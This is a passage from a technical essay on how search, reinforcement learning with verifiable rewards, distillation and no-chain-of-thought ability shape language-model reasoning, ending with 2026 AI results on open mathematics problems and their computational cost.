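Tree search can also help during training. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds MCTS to the kind of reinforcement learning that R1 uses, because models trained that way tend to stop improving after thousands of steps. It attributes the plateau to sampled attempts that keep missing important lines of reasoning. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks, 1.25 points better than the previous best model of that size. A summary in the DAIR.AI Academy's *Reinforcement Learning* adds that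 choosing the next point to explore from anywhere in the tree worked better than the standard rule, which starts at the root each time. The 1.25-point gain is small, but it suggests that structured search can find useful training examples that ordinary sampling misses.

Jang thinks this kind of lookahead may return to language models, though perhaps not in AlphaGo's form. He thinks it suits mathematics better than, say, a business negotiation, because in mathematics it is easier to go back and compare paths. He worries that the selection formula might favour obvious steps that are correct but never solve the problem.

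### Sample whole attempts and check the answers

The method that replaced tree search in most reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes complete attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek first used it to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. Each training step went as follows:

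1. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning in a marked section.
3. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the others for the same question.
4. It made every token in the better attempts more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far the model could change.

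The comparison in step 3 uses a simple formula. If attempt i earned reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets +3.87, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

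The model must therefore sometimes succeed before training can help. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains on its main test, while larger models improved substantially. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% on the same test after this training, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

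That test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final R1, which was trained further to make its reasoning readable and improve its performance on other tasks, scored 79.8%.

The method needs no value network, because it compares each response's reward with the group's average. It also needs no definition of a reasoning step. However, it checks only the final answer, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number receives full reward.

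### One result per attempt, or one target per move

AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a separate target for every move, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives one result for a whole attempt. The table compares 16 of AlphaGo Zero's training games with 16 attempts at a problem, using 150 moves a game and 8,793 tokens an attempt, which was R1's average on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions.

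| | AlphaGo Zero, 16 games | Language model, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Choices made | 2,400 moves | about 141,000 tokens |
| Final results | 16 | 16 |
| Separate targets for individual choices | 2,400 | 0 |
| Search simulations | 3.8 million | 0 |

The language model's training algorithm must estimate from the 16 results which choices mattered. Suppose eight attempts begin with a good substitution and eight with a bad one. Six of the good starts reach the right answer. Two of the bad starts also do, because the model detects the mistake and starts again. Half the attempts succeed, so each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

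The bad substitution gets +1 twice and −1 six times, a total of −4, and the good one gets +4. Training therefore favours the good substitution, even though it rewards the bad one in two attempts. It also reinforces the decision to start again, which appeared only in successful attempts. With fewer attempts, or with thousands of other differences between attempts, luck can easily hide these patterns. A tree search with accurate values would have compared the two substitutions directly.

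Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, describes the same weakness in terms of information. A yes-or-no check provides at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average is about 0.01 bits. Jang adds that AlphaGo avoids the problem of starting with no successes because its search can improve individual moves even before the program can win.

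In Go, the better signal from search justifies the many simulations only because search usually improves on the network. DeepSeek could not get that improvement reliably with text, so a weak signal from a dependable check was more useful than a detailed signal from an unreliable search.

### A search written out as text

R1-Zero still searched, but within its chains of thought, which grew longer as training went on. The model increasingly checked its work, abandoned approaches and tried others, although nobody had shown it examples of this. Attempts that recovered from mistakes presumably succeeded more often, so training reinforced them.

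A chain of thought that tries an approach, backs up and tries another is a search in the sense used for Go, because it examines possible continuations before settling on one. It has no separate tree or selection formula, and the model itself determines when to abandon a line. The model also writes the branches one after another, so a later branch can use results from earlier ones, which separate attempts can't do. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, made 64 attempts at each AIME problem, taking the most common answer raised its accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with single attempts, though the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the value of backtracking.

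In Go, training made the network stronger even when it played without search, whereas R1-Zero improved by learning to use more computation on each problem. R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easier problems from the 2024 competitions and more than 18,000 on the hardest. At this stage, reasoning models were moving away from replacing search with learned judgement.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model of this kind, but OpenAI did not publish its training method. Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that R1 and another Chinese model, Kimi k1.5, were among the first models with published methods to approach the best performance. In DeepSeek's tests, o1 scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. On the 2025 exam, o1 scored 80% and R1, whose training had finished before that exam appeared, scored 75%. By 2026, an open model with only 8 billion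 parameters scored 73.1% on the 2024 exam.

A model's written search does not always determine its answer in the way it appears to. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 chains of thought into trees of the moves each model had considered.

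Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at two reasoning settings, and wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher one. This is good evidence that the extra reasoning helped, since the model was otherwise the same. But the trees were shallow. The deepest line averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model, counting each player's turn separately. Earlier research estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, although it inferred this from the moves they played rather than from anything they wrote. Considering more first moves predicted a higher win rate, but looking further ahead did not after the researchers controlled for the number of first moves.

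Chen and colleagues then tried to use each tree to predict the move the model chose. One method applied minimax to the whole tree, and the other scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The one-move method predicted better for every model they tested. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, while the full-tree method alone was right on 512. Deleting selected paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the choices depended mainly on the shallow part.

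Both prediction methods score positions with a simple formula based on patterns of pieces, so they may misrepresent how a language model evaluates deeper positions. The networks may also look ahead internally, as Leela's does, without showing it in the text. Even so, the result is a reason not to count every branch in a chain of thought as contributing to the answer.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues found a similar mismatch in chess. They trained a language model to name the best move immediately and then used reinforcement learning to make it reason. It played well, but its written reasoning often did not match the move it chose. A model that first learned to predict whole sequences of good moves played about equally well, and its reasoning matched its choices.

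### Does this training add ability?

In 2025 researchers began to dispute whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

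A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then overtook them. They concluded that the training had mostly concentrated probability on solutions the original model could already produce, and had made some other solutions less likely.

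For example, suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises this to 90% on seven of them but reduces it to zero on the other three.

| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 96% |
| After training | 63% | 70% |

The original AlphaGo had a similar trade-off. Its self-play network played better than its imitation network but gave the search worse priors. A model that will make thousands of attempts at an open problem may likewise benefit more from variety among them than from a high success rate on the first.

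One reply is that pass@k counts lucky answers as correct. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include it 64% of the time, and educated guesses would do better. Counting only attempts with sound reasoning could therefore reduce the original model's apparent advantage. This objection is much weaker for programming problems with thorough tests, or for proofs in Lean.

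Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, reported that a model trained for much longer solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made. Both findings could be right, since they involve different lengths of training and different tasks.

R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems in a single attempt and 90.0% when any of 64 attempts could count (pass@64), so repeated sampling still found solutions that one long chain of thought missed. Comparing this pass@64 with that of the model R1 was trained from would show whether training had widened or narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

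Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Even a network with random parameters gives every possible proof a tiny probability, so its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. A solution that appears once in a trillion attempts is practically impossible to find, but training that raises its chance to one in a thousand makes the problem solvable. Comparisons of pass@k are therefore useful when k is a number of attempts that someone could realistically make and check.

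### Training a language model on searches from board games

AlphaZero's method may still help language models indirectly, by generating training data. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained programs related to MuZero to play four small board games: Connect4, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess. At each selected position, the program ran 50 simulations. The team turned the result into a short written explanation of the chosen move, an alternative and, where the search had recorded one, a likely reply. They replayed every line of play to check that it was legal. This produced 15,600 examples, a fifth of them simple questions about the board.

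They then used these examples in two ways. Plain fine-tuning trained the language model to reproduce the explanations. In self-distillation, the model wrote its own response without access to the explanation. A fixed teacher received both the explanation and the response, and training moved the model's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The model therefore learned from its own text, guided by the search, and had a separate target for every token rather than a single reward for the whole answer.

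The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, rose from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, even though none of the examples contained mathematics problems. A control experiment repeated the self-distillation with moves from a rule-based program that does no search.

| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Self-distillation, no search | Self-distillation, with search |
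|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Most of the improvement did not depend on search. The control without search gained 9.8 of the 12.5 points on the 4-billion-parameter model, and 2.7 of the 3.1 points on Qwen3-8B with long reasoning turned off. The remaining 2.7 points on the smaller model can't all be credited to better moves, because the search-based examples also compared alternatives and the control's examples were more compact. Some of the shared gain may have come from a base model learning to follow instructions and present its answers properly, since it had not been trained as an assistant.

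The method made almost no difference to the other two rows. Molfetta and colleagues say that with long reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B was already close to its limit in these tests, although its 62.0% on the 2025 AIME left room to improve. Llama-3.1-8B had far more room, but its average fell slightly. The large gain was therefore limited to one small model and may not carry over to models that already reason well.

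The 4-billion-parameter model also improved at 15 board games it had not trained on, winning 45% of its games, up from 15%. The control without search won 35%. A wider range of training games also helped. With 50 rule sets made by varying five basic games, the mathematics average reached 39.2 after the same number of training steps.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues had less success training a language model to copy written-out searches. They turned Stockfish's analysis into text that described each line of play and explained why the search had dropped it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on this text made it worse at chess, while training on the best moves or best sequences alone worked well. They suggest that the written searches contained too much repetitive wording for each useful move. Mixing a small amount of this text with other data still helped.

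## Language models: training long reasoning into shorter answers

The nearest equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's raw network is a language model answering immediately, with no chain of thought. People often call a reasoning model "distilled" if it takes less compute to run, whether it is a small model that imitates a large model's long reasoning, a model that reaches the same answers with less text, or a model that needs no written reasoning at all. A small model that still reasons at length searches as much as its teacher did, but with a network that takes less compute.

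### Small models that imitate long reasoning

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models trained to imitate it. The company used R1 to help write about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions with full reasoning, and trained existing Qwen and Llama models to reproduce them. The smaller models had no reinforcement learning of their own. The table shows their accuracy on the 2024 AIME in a single attempt.

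| Model | Parameters (billions) | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 14 | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 70 | 70.0% |
| R1 | 671 | 79.8% |

Imitating R1 worked much better than letting a small model learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, and that version reached only 47.0%. A weak model rarely finds good solutions to learn from, while R1 could supply hundreds of thousands.

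The smaller models cut arithmetic by less than they cut total parameters, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The 32-billion-parameter model needs far less memory than R1 but does nearly as much arithmetic per token. The 7-billion-parameter model does about a fifth as much as R1.

In May 2025 DeepSeek again trained a smaller model on R1's reasoning, this time using an updated R1 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The smaller model then scored 86.0% on the same exam, 10 points more than Qwen's own version. But the updated R1 had improved partly by writing more, averaging 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000.

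Alibaba's Qwen team made a more controlled comparison for its Qwen3 models, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Distillation from a larger model raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In this method, the small model wrote its own attempts, and training moved its probability for each token towards the larger model's. The share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts stayed at 90.0% with reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% with distillation, a difference of only one problem on the 30-question exam.

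Imitated reasoning can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) put up to ten problems into one prompt and found that R1's distilled models, which had trained on one problem at a time, tended to lose track of their reasoning or repeat themselves endlessly.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Reinforcement learning can shorten a model's reasoning if the reward depends on length as well as correctness. For Kimi k1.5, the Chinese company Moonshot compared several attempts at the same problem and gave each a length score:

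λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The reward for a correct attempt includes λ, a length score that is higher for shorter attempts. The reward for a wrong attempt includes λ only if λ is negative, so a short wrong answer gets no bonus. For example, if four attempts use 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, their values of λ are +0.5, +0.25, 0 and −0.5. If the shortest attempt is wrong, it gets 0 instead of +0.5.

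How much this reduces accuracy depends on the problems. Moonshot's short-reasoning model scored 94.6% on MATH-500, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, against 96.2% for the long-reasoning version. On the harder 2024 AIME, it used only 3,272 tokens on average but scored 60.8%, against 77.5% for the long-reasoning version.

Another approach is to train the model to imitate shortened versions of existing solutions. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Leong and colleagues, 2025) deleted the less important tokens from a model's correct reasoning and trained the model on what was left. On the GSM8K word problems, this cut a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's output from 313 tokens per answer to 181 and lowered its accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

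Shorter answers like these don't show that the network has learned to do any of the reasoning without writing it out. A model that stops checking a sum for the third time writes less, but it does no more of the calculation internally than before. AlphaZero's training changed what the network could judge without looking ahead. To show the same kind of change in a language model, researchers have to remove steps that the model needs.

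### Removing the steps altogether

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, did this gradually. They first trained a model to write out all the steps of a calculation and then the answer. At each later stage they removed a few more tokens from the start of the steps, and trained the model to produce whatever remained:

loss = −log P(remaining steps and answer | question)

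Eventually no steps remain, and the model has to answer without any intermediate reasoning. Each removal makes the loss jump because the model has not been trained with so few steps. To soften the jumps, training occasionally removes more tokens than the schedule requires, which gives the model some early training for the next stage.

The method taught GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out the steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed on numbers longer than four digits. This is strong evidence for absorption, because only the training changed, not the network's design.

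Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, absorbed only part of the reasoning on GSM8K. It solved 38% of the problems when trained to answer directly, 51% after training that gradually removed the written steps, and 68% when it could write its steps. Word problems vary far more than multiplications, so one compact procedure can't cover them all.

In a simpler task called parity, the model must find the product of a set of numbers that are each +1 or −1. With eight numbers, the written steps would be four products of pairs, then two products of those, then the answer. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn to do these steps internally when training removes the intermediate products in stages.

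### What models can solve without writing anything

As far as is publicly known, no leading commercial model was trained in quite this way, but these models have quickly become better at answering mathematics questions immediately. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) measured this ability on 907 fairly easy competition problems, requiring each model to give only a number, with no working. In some tests, the prompt repeated the problem five times or included a count from 1 to 300 before the model answered.

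| Model | Problem given once | Given five times | Followed by counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1% | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

The counting contains no information about the problem, yet it helped the stronger models about as much as repeating the question did. A transformer does some computation at every token it reads, so the extra text allows more parallel computation, but the model can't use it to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

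With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems. Writing out its reasoning therefore roughly doubled the number it solved, even though the problems were easy.

Greenblatt avoided the best-known competitions because Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80–90% of their past problems, regardless of difficulty. This suggests it had memorised the answers. On the new set, its success rate fell smoothly as problems got harder, which is better evidence that it was working out the answers.

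In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) converted these scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon here is how long a strong school competitor would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Opus 4.5, answering immediately, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and time horizons had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more reliable than the number of minutes.

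GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was well above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model correctly answered 77% of 897 problems, which appear to be from Greenblatt's set, with no reasoning tokens. Its time horizon on them was about 24 minutes, with a range of 17 to 41, while Greenblatt's trend would have predicted about 7. When the prompt also included a count to 500, Astra's accuracy rose by 12 points to about 89%, nearly what Opus 4.5 had achieved with thousands of reasoning tokens.

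Here a later model matched an earlier one while writing almost nothing, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training because the two models come from different companies and differ in size and design. Many of the problems are also old enough to have been in Astra's training data.

Across a wider set of tests, Astra's horizon is much less certain. It scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, so there were too few hard problems to show where it starts to fail. Fitting a curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. The researchers considered this implausible, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Their overall guess of 15 to 40 minutes depends heavily on that assumption.

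Astra's results also varied by task. It solved 78% of chess puzzles immediately, but only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine a sudoku-like grid with arithmetic. Chess puzzles often contain patterns that a network can learn to recognise, while a hard sudoku usually requires eliminating possibilities one after another. A model that answers immediately has nowhere to keep track of those possibilities.

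Rohan Subramani (2026) tested how many dependent facts the model can chain together. In one question, the model had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Other versions described Belgrade indirectly, which added steps at the start.

| Where the question starts | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
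| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital city down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts the limit at four or five steps for Astra and two or three for its predecessor, Sol, when some of the facts are fairly obscure. The tests were informal, with 20 to 50 attempts at each question, but Subramani had made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. A person who knew the facts could answer even the longest version in under two minutes, so the number of steps that depend on each other seems to limit Astra more than how long the question would take a person.

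### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The structure of a transformer gives a mathematical reason to expect such a limit. A transformer sends each token through a fixed series of layers. In an ordinary transformer, the later layers at one position can't pass anything back to the earlier layers at the next position, except through the token the model writes. If a model has 100 layers, and each layer counts as one step, an immediate answer can depend on at most 100 sequential steps. Writing 1,000 tokens first raises that maximum to about 100,000.

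Theorists describe the limit using classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits that may grow wider, but not deeper, for longer inputs, and whose gates can each take a majority vote among their inputs. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps can grow as a power of the input's length. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the length, they remain in TC⁰.

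So if P contains any problem outside TC⁰, training cannot make a fixed-depth transformer solve that problem at every input length without writing intermediate steps. Theorists widely believe such problems exist, but nobody had proved it when these results first appeared. The theorems also assume that the network's numerical precision grows only slowly with input length.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups many times, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. A model that writes down the order after every rearrangement needs only simple steps. The task lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow deeper with the logarithm of the input's length. It was also widely believed, but unproved, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

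But the limit for this problem matters little in practice. A network could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 rearrangements and 20 for about a million, so a model with 100 layers might handle any realistic number of them, if it learned the method in training.

Repeated squaring is harder to shorten. TheSquaring procedure takes a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeats with that remainder. Each step needs the previous result, and no general shortcut is known unless one can factor the fixed number. Without a shortcut, a thousand squarings would take about a thousand sequential steps, more than the layers of any current model could provide. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) reports training small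 transformers on both tasks and on evaluating logic circuits. The transformers could represent the correct procedure only with a chain of thought. Multiplying two numbers, which GPT-2 learned to do without written steps, is in TC⁰.

The theorems reveal little about typical mathematical problems, because they concern correct answers on every input, however long, while a useful model needs to be right often on problems of ordinary size. Go on boards of arbitrary size is far harder than anything in TC⁰, yet AlphaGo Zero's raw network played above the level of a professional on the standard board. A network can sometimes recognise an answer that would take many steps to derive. Nobody knows how much of a mathematician's reasoning must be done step by step, like repeated squaring, and how much is search that better judgement could avoid.

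A model asked for a proof also writes out steps as part of its answer. Even if it starts the proof immediately, it can use every line it has written when writing the lines that follow.

Changing the model's design can raise the limit. A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, sends a token through some of its layers several times before writing the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has begun to use this technique. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that more passes may let a model write fewer reasoning tokens, but that using a larger model would have the same effect. The depth is still bounded as long as the number of passes is fixed.

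Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring this by the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. According to Subramani, Astra's depth on this kind of measure is apparently within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model, so extra depth alone is a weak explanation for Astra's improvement. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to look up facts stored in its early layers. In an ordinary transformer, if the first fact in a chain emerges only in a late layer, those early layers can't use it to find the second.

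### GPT-6 Astra against its predecessor

Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol gives a rough test of absorption, since OpenAI built both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the new model can solve problems with fewer written steps. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that Astra scored 62 on coding tasks to Sol's 55 and used a third as many tokens, with both models at their highest reasoning setting.

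Astra used fewer tokens than Sol, but the average coding task cost about 15% more because OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra. Prices are an imperfect guide to computation, but they are a reason not to assume that a third of the tokens means a third of the computation. The same caution applied to the comparison between AlphaZero and Stockfish.

Without written reasoning, Astra did not generally match Sol at its best. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Astra scored 89%, against Sol's 94.6% with reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, Astra scored 55% in a version that asks only for a short answer. Sol scored 92.5% on the usual version. With reasoning, Astra scored 96.0% on the usual version of GPQA Diamond and 95.0% on that of ARC-AGI-2.

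Astra also still scores higher when it reasons at length. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives it 43 points on a general index at low effort, 52 at medium and 57 at the maximum. Comparable scores for Sol at each setting would show how much effort Astra needs to match Sol's best, but they don't seem to be available.

With reasoning turned off, Astra did beat Sol's best score on one test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI reports 7.8% for Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at every setting. In the runs below, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep.

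| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The 35.2% doesn't only measure what Astra can do without writing, because its notes and many moves let it work through a game in stages. Sol's score may also come from a different set-up. The costs are more informative. With reasoning turned off, the test cost nearly twice as much as at maximum effort and Astra's score was much lower. The higher cost was presumably because Astra made many more moves.

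## Open problems solved in 2026: how much search the models used

Between May and November 2026, language models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved a series of well-known open problems in mathematics. Open problems are useful for studying search because a model can't recall a published solution. The companies published different details about their runs, so the amounts of computation are hard to compare. The table starts with First Proof, a February trial on research problems whose authors had solved them but not published the answers. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

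| Result | Problems tried | Solved | Computation reported | Human guidance | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof (February) | 10 | probably at least 5 | – | prompting by hand | outside experts |
| Unit distance (May) | – | 1 | – | a direct query | outside mathematicians |
| "Ten advances" (August) | – | 10 | about $2,000 of tokens in total | help with the manuscripts | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | all open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others | 1 | 130 billion output tokens | choice of problems | Lean |
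| 722 manuscripts (October) | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for most results | mostly one prompt each | Lean for some |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | 1 | 1 | – | repeated guidance from an expert | Lean, with several independent checkers |

### What the results say

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians long believed that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement. OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a factor that grows as a fixed power of n. It had no surrounding program to search through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. The model therefore searched in its own chain of thought,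 though OpenAI may have run the query more than once.

The August results came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, before the model was released. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that there had been no progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Lower limits on how much of a high-dimensional space equal spheres can fill |
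| Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially lower limits on how many strings of 0s and 1s can all differ in at least a given number of places, and similar limits for points on spheres |
| Non-sofic groups | Some groups cannot be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False: certain groups are not uniquely determined by the algebras of operators built from them |
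| Arithmetic circuits | A formula for the permanent, a relative of the determinant, must have a size of at least the order of n⁴/log n |
| Quantum parallel repetition | If two players with shared quantum states can't be sure of winning a game, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Finding even a roughly closest point in a lattice is hard |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume, in every dimension, of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only lattice point inside it |
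| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | The number of points needed to force a one-colour triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours |
| Extremal numbers | Answers to two Erdős problems about how many links a network can have without containing given patterns |

In September OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". They found a singularity in the three-dimensional equations, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The October manuscripts cover hundreds of problems across mathematics and theoretical computer science.

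The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If true, it gives the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude have claimed a proof of the hypothesis and of a generalised version for a family of related functions.

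### Counting the failures

OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten August solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 per problem on average. The estimate excludes the cost of writing the manuscripts and Lean proofs and, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out, the cost of any problems the model failed to solve. Willison took the $2,000 to be the price of each solution, but OpenAI gives it as the total.

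The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that, for the October release, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family corresponds to one of the problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them and failed on the rest.

Most of the results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a more expensive version of OpenAI's chatbot. If the failed attempts ran for as long as the successful ones, all the attempts together took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family of results. If the failure rate had been the same in August, each solution would have cost about $2,150 instead of $200.

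OpenAI warned that the October results without a Lean proof may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Counts of the results also differ. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, gives 706, while Quanta gives 377.

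A 9% success rate across the collection, from a single prompt per problem, can't show how much more a longer search would have found. If the model had a 9% chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve about 60% of them, but if it solved the same 9% nearly every time and never solved the rest, further attempts would add nothing. The true figure for ten attempts is probably somewhere in between, and only repeated attempts would reveal it.

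The success rate was higher on First Proof, a much smaller set of problems. OpenAI (2026) judged that at least five of its model's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, and withdrew its earlier claim to have solved a sixth problem. But people had already solved all ten problems, and OpenAI's staff manually guided the model. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the company later expected to handle problems of this kind with a simple prompting strategy. Such a strategy would replace the human guidance but might not reduce the computation.

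### What prices and tokens measure

OpenAI calculated the $2,000 figure using the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, although Astra did the work. It later charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra, so the same computation would cost about $5,000 at Astra's prices.

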